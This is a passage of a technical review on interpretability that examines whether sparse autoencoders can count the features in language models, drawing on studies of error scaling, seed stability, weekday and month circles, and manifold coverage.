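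Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for rugby include sports, words starting with R, and Ireland. Those for the Android operating system include mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

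To check these descriptions more systematically, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, match descriptions of meta-latents to the latent they came from, given five options, four of them random. On a sample of 1,000 latents, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. So the directions a small SAE learns from activations can also serve as components of a large SAE's latents.

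Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size produces a unique and complete set of atomic features. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and recommend trying several sizes to see which works best for the task. Their results on particular tasks don't favour one size either. The effect of dictionary size on how accurately a single latent could make predictions varied across eight data sets. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on a test of removing one concept without affecting others, though not at every step. Gao and colleagues used a different SAE design on the same layer of the same model, and found that their measures, including how well the best single latent could predict each of 61 known properties, generally improved with more latents.

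The evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving nearly half unexplained. For the Einstein latent, the unexplained part could be what is specific to Einstein. A model might have a separate Einstein feature whose direction lies close to those for scientists and Germany because the topics are related, and a meta-SAE could still split it into the same parts.

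The matching test doesn't rule this out. Choosing Einstein over four random topics requires only that the parts be related to him. The test is also slightly circular, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each meta-latent's description after seeing descriptions of the latents on which that meta-latent was active, including the one GPT-4o-mini later had to identify. This probably had only a small effect, since there were about 85 latents per meta-latent.

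A more basic limitation is that a meta-SAE decomposes the SAE's weights, not the model's behaviour. It can show that the Einstein direction is close to a sum of other directions, but not that the model processes Einstein as a combination of "scientist" and "Germany". Testing that would require changing the part for Germany, for example, and seeing whether the model's predictions about Einstein changed accordingly.

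The analyst also chooses the number of meta-latents. A meta-SAE with 49,152 meta-latents could assign one to each original latent and explain all the variance without decomposing any of them. A smaller meta-SAE may merge correlated parts, as any SAE that is too small does. The number of meta-latents, 2,304, is therefore no better a count of atomic features than the number of original latents, 49,152.

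### Looking for a total in the error curve

The errors in the GPT-2 table fall smoothly, and one might hope to estimate F by extending the curve. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to SAEs from the original Gemma Scope collection, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Their dictionaries ranged from about 16,000 to 1 million latents, and at each size they used the SAE with an L0 closest to 60. They measured unexplained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses, and found that it was approximately

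0.186 + 2.708 · D^(−0.317)

This gives an unexplained variance of about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for 1,048,576. If the trend continued, the unexplained variance would approach 0.186 but never go below it.

The curve has no point at which the dictionary is complete, so an analyst who picks a size is choosing how much error to tolerate. Each doubling of D removes about 20% of the remaining distance to the limit of 0.186. Coming within 0.01 of that limit would take about 47 million latents, and coming within 0.001 would take about 67 billion.

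The measurements so far don't rule out a definite total either. Suppose the layer had exactly 10 million features, and SAEs learned them one by one in order of importance. The error could follow the fitted curve until D reached 10 million and then stay at about 0.202. But the largest dictionary in the fit has only about a million latents, and up to that size the data would look the same if there were 100 million features or no limit at all. Someone would have to train a dictionary larger than F to see the difference. Even then, the curve would flatten only if surplus latents couldn't reduce the error in other ways, such as by splitting features or fitting noise.

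The constant 0.186 suggests that some of the activation would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. Engels and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter". To study it, they fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the activation. They used 150,000 activations to fit the map and another 97,000 to test it. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE.

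On this layer, adding the predicted error to the SAE's reconstruction left about 12.2% of the variance unexplained, and this percentage hardly changed with dictionary size. The unexplained variance therefore has one part that shrinks as the dictionary grows and two that appear to stay constant.

| Dictionary size (D) | Total unexplained variance | Shrinks as D grows | Constant, linearly predictable | Constant, not linearly predictable |
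|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows to features it hasn't learned yet. On this interpretation, these features account for 40% of the unexplained variance at 16,384 latents but only 15% at about a million. If so, larger SAEs of the same kind couldn't remove most of the remaining error.

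A small share of the variance could still contain many features. If a feature appears on one token in a million and contributes a tenth of the average variance when it does, it accounts for one ten-millionth of the total. About 330,000 such features would fit into the 0.033 left unexplained at the largest size. Converting the missing variance into a number of missing features requires knowing how common and how strong those features are.

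The unpredictable part of the error seems to differ in kind from the rest. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each type of error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable error reconstructed its data less well, and its latents were harder to interpret. But the unpredictable error still affects the model's predictions. When they inserted reconstructions containing only one type of error into the model, each type harmed its predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size.

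Some of this error comes from the SAE rather than the model's activations. With the decoder fixed, a slower search for the best latent values reduced the error very slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model reduced it more. The apparent limit therefore partly reflects how SAEs encode activations, and a different method might have a lower one.

Gao and colleagues had also found that their curves fitted much better with a constant term. They hadn't expected to need one, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any activation by having a latent for every possible point. The constant therefore describes only the dictionary sizes they tested. This apparent limit also depends on k, the number of active latents the analyst chooses. Their formula for GPT-4 puts the constant at about 0.20 of the variance when k is 32 and 0.16 when k is 512.

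As a control, SAEs were trained on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, which contains no features. The error still fell as the dictionary size D grew, roughly in proportion to D^(−0.04). On GPT-2 activations with a similar number of dimensions, the exponent was about −0.26. Doubling the dictionary therefore removed about 3% of the error on noise, compared with about 16% of the reducible error on GPT-2.

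The steeper curve is evidence that GPT-2's activations have structure that pure noise lacks. But a falling error alone doesn't show that an SAE is finding more features, because the error also falls on pure noise, which has no features. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, possibly including some noise. With an exponent of −0.04, the error on noise would fall by only about 15% as the dictionary grew 64-fold. Such a slow decline could easily look like a constant over a limited range of sizes.

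The same research compared models of different sizes related to GPT-4. At k = 32, SAEs for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. This could be because larger models have more features, because their activations contain more unstructured variation, or because their features are harder to reconstruct with 32 latents.

### Counting the latents that fire

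Another approach is to train an oversized dictionary and count only the latents that ever fire. A version of this worked for Sharkey and colleagues on artificial data, where dead latents appeared once D exceeded F. If the same happened on a real model, the number of live latents would level off as the dictionary grew. On Claude 3 Sonnet, it instead grew roughly in proportion to D^0.7.

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a longer series of dictionary sizes on an image generator in *ELROND*. They repeatedly generated images from one prompt and calculated how the representation of a word in the prompt would have to change to turn one image into another. This gave a list of 2,048 numbers, called a gradient, for each pair of images. For the word "monster", they trained SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 gradients, with k fixed at 32, and counted every latent that fired at least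 once.

| Dictionary size (D) | Live latents | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

The two right-hand columns show that the number of live latents rises by between 41% and 49% each time the dictionary size doubles, with no sign of slowing, while their share falls steadily. The falling share doesn't necessarily mean that the SAEs are running out of directions to find. If the smallest dictionary had already found everything, the number of live latents should have stayed near 1,497.

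Skierś and colleagues conclude that most of the extra capacity goes unused, and they choose the smallest dictionary as the most efficient. Efficiency is a sensible reason to pick a size, but it doesn't show that there are about 1,500 directions to find.

The exact numbers probably don't apply to language models. The data are gradients for a single concept, and the largest dictionary has more latents than there are gradients to train it on. Each gradient activates 32 latents, so a live latent fires about 1,070 times on average in the smallest dictionary but only about 170 times in the largest. Some live latents in the larger dictionaries may therefore reflect a few particular pairs of images.

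Training methods also affect how many latents stay alive. Gao and colleagues kept all but 7% of their latents alive by initializing the encoder weights to match the decoder's and adding a second training objective, in which dead latents reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. Every practical SAE leaves some error, so a dead latent nearly always has something to learn, even if it is only noise.

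The number of live latents is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on F. It can exceed F because several live latents may duplicate, split or combine the same features, and it can fall below F because one live latent may cover several features and rare features may have no latent.

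## Repeated training runs and what they reproduce

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a seed. If the latents match features of the model, a second run with a different seed should find the same latents. If many of them change with the seed, a count of latents partly reflects the training run.

### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,041 in another. The simplest way to pair them, as in SAE stitching, is to match each latent to its nearest neighbour by decoder direction, but several latents can then have the same neighbour. One-to-one assignment prevents this by matching each latent at most once. It selects the pairing with the highest average similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently.

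In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched latents one-to-one between each pair of runs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They call a latent "shared" if both matchings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each, and an "orphan" otherwise.

A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. It is still well above chance, since in 768 dimensions the nearest of 16,384 random directions typically has a similarity of only about 0.14. A stricter threshold or definition of a match lowers the matched share. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, the share of latents above 0.7, and the share that meet Paulo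 and Belrose's definition. It also leaves out latents whose encoder and decoder directions hardly agree, which changes the total used to calculate the shares.

### From 30% to 94%

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. On a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%. In further tests on Pythia, the overlap fell when they increased the dictionary size or k, and rose with longer training.

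Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in each Pythia dictionary were orphans, with no counterpart in any of the other eight. The nine dictionaries together therefore contain roughly 103,000 latents that appear in only one run, so counting every latent found by any run would give more than three times D.

These shares seem hard to reconcile with the control by Leask and colleagues, in which 94% of latents had a counterpart in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size. That control was looser, since it compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same one. But Paulo and Belrose found that switching to nearest-neighbour matching hardly changed their own results. They suggest that the difference comes from dictionary size and training method instead. The GPT-2 SAEs used a ReLU with an activity penalty, while most of theirs used TopK.

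*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, the paper estimated the probability that another run contains a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. It calls a latent stable if this probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The JumpReLU variant in the table below learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

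| Training method | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The training method therefore probably explains much of the gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because the TopK latents in this experiment reappeared with an average probability of about 75%, well above the 42% on Pythia. The models, layers and dictionary sizes differ, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match.

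The advantage of the activity penalty is disputed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs in the settings they selected. Different numbers of dead latents may explain some of the disagreement, since a dead latent gets little training and is therefore unlikely to resemble any latent in another run.

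### What stable latents contribute

In the main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with k fixed at 64. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Together with the shares in the table, these rates imply that about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable, about 3 are unstable, and the rest fall in between.

The researchers compared deleting a set of stable latents with deleting four times as many unstable ones. Deleting the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Stable latents fire only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so frequency alone doesn't explain the difference.

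Unstable latents also respond to parts of words more often than stable ones do, and to phrases less often. A language model wrote descriptions of the latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, and "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents fire on words that start with "Tro" or "Whit", while a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar negations.

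How often a latent fires only partly predicts whether it recurs across runs. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often appeared in all nine runs and the rarest appeared in only one, but many orphans fired more often than latents shared by every run. Orphans can also be meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would fire. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of about 0.10 and seemed unrelated.

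### The same subspace, different directions

A latent can fail to recur even when both runs capture the same information. Suppose part of the activation varies freely within a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point in the plane with non-negative values, and so can the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction in one set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5. If one run produces the first set and the other run produces the second, none of these latents has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

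Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could produce instability in artificial data. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to one plane, and made each activation by adding eight of them together. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

An analyst who looked only at the plane could defend a count of two, because it has two dimensions, three, because an SAE needs at least three non-negative latents to cover it, or 20, because the generator used 20 features. Agreement between runs can show that there is a two-dimensional plane without showing which directions in it are features or how many features there are.

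The data did contain some information about the 20 directions. The researchers selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the stable latents' part of the reconstruction from each. The remainders clustered around the true directions, and using the cluster centres as latents partly recovered the missing features. So in this case the SAE's solution was more ambiguous than the data. However, the clustering method required the number of features, 20, as an input, and that is the number an analyst would want to find.

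GPT-2 shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as for its own. A linear classifier trained to identify one run's unstable latents by their decoder directions worked about as well on another run.

But the shared region has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over, was 0.59 to 0.65 of the layer's width, or about 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions, depending on how strictly the researchers defined "unstable". Equally large sets of stable latents had an effective rank of about 620. So even the dimension is only approximately determined in the real model. A subspace this large would also capture more than half the squared length of a random direction, so overlap between runs is less surprising than it would be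 for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

### Agreement from a shared start

Runs can also agree because they share an initialization. Brzozowski and Chung studied archetypal SAEs, a design by Fel and colleagues that keeps each latent's direction close to a weighted average of representative data points. Fel and colleagues reported more stable dictionaries and credited this constraint. But all their runs used the same representative points as initial decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

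Brzozowski and Chung trained two archetypal SAEs on Pythia 160M from different random initializations. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run, measured as one minus the cosine similarity, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For two ordinary TopK SAEs it fell further, to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

They also gave ordinary TopK SAEs the shared starting points. After training, the average distance under one-to-one assignment was 0.112, lower than the 0.170 for archetypal SAEs with the same start and the 0.200 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. This shows that a shared start can produce agreement without the archetypal constraint, although the experiment covers only one layer of one language model and a vision model on images of rabbits, with no search over settings.

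They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, which is convergence from different starts. Only stabilization is evidence that the activations determine the latents. The problem may extend to public collections such as Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed, so matches between its layers may partly reflect the shared seed.

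Cosine similarity can overstate agreement because activations often have a mean far from zero, and directions taken from the raw data all include that mean. On Pythia, subtracting the mean activation reduced the average similarity between representative points from 0.36 to 0.002.

### How much data the latents need

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs instead of for each input. Only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million activations, and 29% did at 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already very close to the reference's at 25 million and 50 million. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct a layer about equally well even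 when most of their latents differ.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, as a dataset grows, the latents of an SAE trained on a random fraction of it approach those of an SAE trained on all of it. The most demanding condition is that every best solution contains the same latents. Interchangeable directions in a plane violate this condition, so more data wouldn't determine which ones an SAE learns. In the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

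### Counting only the latents that recur

One response is to count only the latents that keep reappearing. This would remove many accidents of a single run, but the resulting number still depends on the dictionary size. Multiplying the stable shares that Gerasimov and colleagues report for TopK SAEs by D gives these approximate counts:

| Model and layer | D = 16,384 | D = 32,768 | D = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
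| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 | 14,400 | 28,300 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 9,200 | 18,000 | 31,600 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 8,400 | 18,600 | 20,700 |

For GPT-2, the count nearly doubles each time the dictionary size doubles. The Pythia row seems to level off only because the unstable share jumped to 47% in the largest dictionary. The other two Pythia layers tested don't level off, so a training problem is at least as likely an explanation as a true limit.

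The rule would wrongly exclude some rare features. A feature present on one token in a million appears only about 1,000 times in a billion tokens, and whether an SAE learns a latent for it may depend on the seed. If 30% of runs learn one, the rule excludes the feature, even though the model is the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that less stable latents can be useful. They built a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often across runs and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, but this training moved some of its latents towards directions that recur less often.

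The rule would also admit errors that every run makes. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, every run with room for nine latents could find the same nine combinations instead of the six simple features, and all nine would pass. Absorption and feature splitting can also recur, because all the runs minimise the same objective. These shared errors may be part of why the stable count keeps growing with D. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, both gave every run the same text in the same order, so a latent that reflects a quirk of that text could recur too.

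Crowding can also produce matches. If each dictionary in the plane example had four evenly spaced latents instead of three, every latent would be within 45 degrees of a latent in the other run and would count as a match, even though no direction in the plane is special.

Recurrence does detect some failures that other scores miss. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet which scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. Dictionaries like these would hardly match if trained from different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, although many of the latents in those SAEs still had descriptions that scored well.

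Two latents with matching directions may still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder similarity and how many pass a test on the model's output.

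## Features that take more than one direction

When two SAEs cover the same plane with different sets of latents, neither set gives a natural count of features. Language models may contain many such cases, because one concept can occupy several dimensions. The best-known example is the days of the week, whose activations lie on a circle in calendar order in several models. An analyst could count the circle as one feature, two dimensions, or seven latents if the SAE has one for each day.

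### A definition of one feature

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that gives each input on which it is active a point in a space of one or more dimensions. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it is either separable or a mixture. It is separable if it splits into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names. It is a mixture if some of the points lie in a lower-dimensional space and the rest lie outside it. A set of dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own dimension and only one could be active at a time. A feature that is neither is irreducible and counts as one, however many dimensions it has.

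Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the paper uses two scores for points in a plane. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations, and it is zero if the feature is separable. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line.

The mixture index doesn't distinguish well between a ring and seven separate points. With the band width that Engels and colleagues use, seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon would score 2/7, or 0.29, because a line can pass through two of them. Points spread evenly around the circle would score about 0.22. But under the strict definition, the seven points would be a mixture, so whether the weekdays count as one feature depends on whether the model also uses the space between them.

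The researchers looked for candidates by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups for GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, while the first corresponds to how strongly the group is active. The whole shape is therefore closer to a cone, so the weekdays take up three dimensions.

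### What patching established

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to solve problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but solved only 8 and 10, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

Patching replaces part of an activation and measures the effect on the output. The researchers fitted a linear map from the five main components of the activation to a point on a circle. They moved this point to the position of a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of both models, this patch changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. A plane found from SAE latents in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the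 activations.

These patching results are good evidence that the plane contains enough information to change the answer. They don't show that the model treats the circle as a single variable, because seven separate weekday features with directions in the same plane would give the same results. The team also tried other angles and distances from the centre in Mistral, and the predicted day depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day, so a point between Monday and Tuesday could not produce an intermediate answer.

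In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation for Monday slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This is weak evidence that the model represents the days of the week continuously.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they encode time. Explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the plane, based on the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

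The space between days didn't represent uncertainty either. When a sentence presented two days as equally likely, most activations moved towards the centre but stayed near the line from it to one of the days. In ordinary web text, the activations looked scattered at first. They formed seven distinct clusters once the researchers made seven versions of each excerpt, changing only the day, and subtracted the average activation across the versions.

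They also moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2 and measured the effect in layer 28. The effect changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They interpret this as a sign of seven discrete states, because earlier work found that small changes matter less near activations that occur naturally. But they acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify such activations, and that scores for the weekday words explain part of the pattern. Weekdays themselves are discrete, so the result may not apply to colours or temperatures.

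### A circle from twelve separate features

Circles can also arise when a network compresses separate features that occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on data with twelve features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

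A linear autoencoder with two dimensions shows why compression produces a circle. It keeps the two principal components with the most variance. If the correlation between months depends only on their distance in the calendar, the principal components are waves around the year. Suppose the strongest two are the sine and cosine with a period of twelve months. The directions of months i and j then overlap by

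⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ = (1/6) cos(30° × (i − j))

December's overlap is 0.167 with itself, 0.144 with January and −0.167 with June. So when December appears in a text, the reading for January rises too. This interference helps the reconstruction when January is also likely to appear. If all twelve months are present, their contributions cancel.

The team found the same geometry in an autoencoder trained to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. The month words formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear readout still recovered them with an R² of 0.98. On this account, the circle contains twelve features, one for the presence of each month, whereas Engels and colleagues would count a month circle as one feature if it were irreducible.

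Prieto and colleagues contrast such "presence-coding" features with "value-coding" features, which record a quantity. They trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another. Its training data contained no correlations between cities that could have produced a map, but a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

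If a circle appears without matching correlations in the data, compression can't explain it. In ordinary text, though, neighbouring months occur together, so a circle that matches those correlations could come from compression or from a calculation the model needs it for. A better test might be to train language models of different widths on the same text. A circle caused by compression should tend to break up in a wider layer, as it did in the small autoencoders, whereas one the model needs for a calculation should remain.

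The empty space between weekdays doesn't settle the question either, because a value code for a variable with seven possible values would also leave it empty. Networks trained on modular addition, for example, represent whole numbers by sines and cosines and calculate with them. Evidence of which quantities the later layers use would be more direct. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of Llama by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the computation.

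### Covering a curve with latents

Even if a curve is one feature of the model, an SAE may use many latents to represent it. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius one, with m directions spaced evenly around it, and the SAE uses only the nearest direction for each point. The average squared error is then

½ (1 − sin(2π/m) / (2π/m))

The error is about 0.064 for 7 latents, 0.017 for 14 and 0.004 for 28. Each doubling removes roughly three-quarters of the remaining error without finding another feature. In the earlier two-Gaussian example, surplus latents were worthwhile only because of noise, but a curve can make them worthwhile without it.

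Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a feature manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and the SAE uses this group for every point. In shattering, different latents cover different regions and rarely fire together. In dilution, which lies between these cases, several overlapping latents fire at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

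The first test used artificial data with 48 known manifolds, four of them active at a time. With 512 latents, compact capture was best when k, the number of active latents, was near four. Lower values shattered the manifolds, and higher values diluted them. The choice of k therefore also affects how many latents represent one manifold.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using five designs: the standard activity penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. For each known manifold, such as temperature, colour or age, they selected the most useful latents one by one and measured how well the selected latents reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold spans, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

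Bhalla and colleagues' results for calendar years show how hard it is to count these latents. In most of the SAEs, some latents fired on years that share a last digit, and others carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat both kinds as parts of one curved representation, but the model might represent the decade and the last digit separately. Some of the apparent fragmentation would then be a correct division into two features.

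Latents from different SAEs matched poorly when compared by decoder direction. They matched much better when the researchers compared only how the latents responded to points on one manifold. Similarly, a subspace shared between training runs can be reproducible even if the individual latents aren't.

### When common manifolds take most of the latents

A larger dictionary could use its extra latents to find rare features or to cover common manifolds more finely. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this choice mathematically. They rank features by how often they occur and assume that the frequency of feature i is

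pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1 + α))

A larger α means that frequency falls more steeply down the ranking. If an SAE gives feature i a number mᵢ of latents, its loss on that feature is mᵢ^(−β). A smaller β means that extra latents bring slower improvement, but also that the improvement continues for longer. The SAE minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢ^(−β), subject to Σᵢ mᵢ = D

One more latent for feature i reduces the loss by an amount proportional to pᵢ mᵢ^(−β−1). At the best allocation, this reduction is the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent would help. It follows that

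mᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α) / (1 + β)

The SAE stops finding new features at the rank where mᵢ falls to about one. If β is greater than α, γ is below one, so the allocation falls slowly with rank and the number of features found grows in proportion to D. If β is smaller than α, γ is above one, and the most common features take nearly all the latents. The number of features found then grows only as D^((1 + β)/(1 + α)), so the share of latents that represent new features approaches zero as D grows.

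Applying these formulas with α = 0.5 gives approximately:

| Dictionary size (D) | β | Features found | Latents on the most common feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 260,000 | 11,500 |
| 10 million | 1 | 2.6 million | 64,000 |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 20,000 | 235,000 |
| 10 million | 0.2 | 122,000 | 2.3 million |

Even with β = 1, where the number of features found grows in proportion to D, the dictionary has about four times as many latents as features found. If every feature were a simple on-or-off direction, each would need only one latent, and the two numbers would be equal. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold with slowly diminishing returns, Michaud and colleagues found that 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

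The error curve doesn't show which case applies. In this model, the total loss falls as D^(−α) if α is smaller than β, and as D^(−β) otherwise. The exponent of 0.317 fitted earlier to the Gemma dictionaries could therefore reflect either feature frequencies or the gains from covering manifolds more finely.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in the regime where β is smaller than α, because they know neither exponent. They tried to estimate α from how often latents fire. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, firing frequency was proportional to rank to the power −0.74 and −0.57, which they take to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would imply a negative α, which the model doesn't allow. Splitting and absorption also make latent frequencies a poor guide to feature frequencies. Another speculative estimate, based on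 how language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

The estimate of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. A β this low would put SAEs in the regime where latents pile up, even with the lowest estimate of α. But when the distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that latents piling up is not a serious problem in practice, because the circles in language models also vary in strength.

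Bhalla and colleagues found more latents per manifold than this argument suggests, but their experiment doesn't measure β, which describes what happens as the number of latents available to one manifold grows. They selected latents from dictionaries of only two sizes.

If thousands of latents covered a low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions should be crowded together, so Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, few latents had a nearly identical neighbour, and in one SAE they examined, these neighbours were all dead. An image model had more near-identical pairs, but these could be simple duplicates. Their model also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, which real SAEs violate.

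### Grouping latents before counting

If several latents cover one feature, an analyst could group them and count the groups. The simplest method, which Engels and colleagues used, links latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above some threshold. It works best when a manifold has many latents. With 24 latents evenly spaced on a circle, each has a similarity of 0.97 to its neighbours, so a chain of links can connect them all, even those pointing in opposite directions. With four, neighbours are perpendicular and no positive threshold connects them. Lowering the threshold risks joining unrelated features. Engels and colleagues are unsure why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features, and suggest that their clustering may be too weak to find some.

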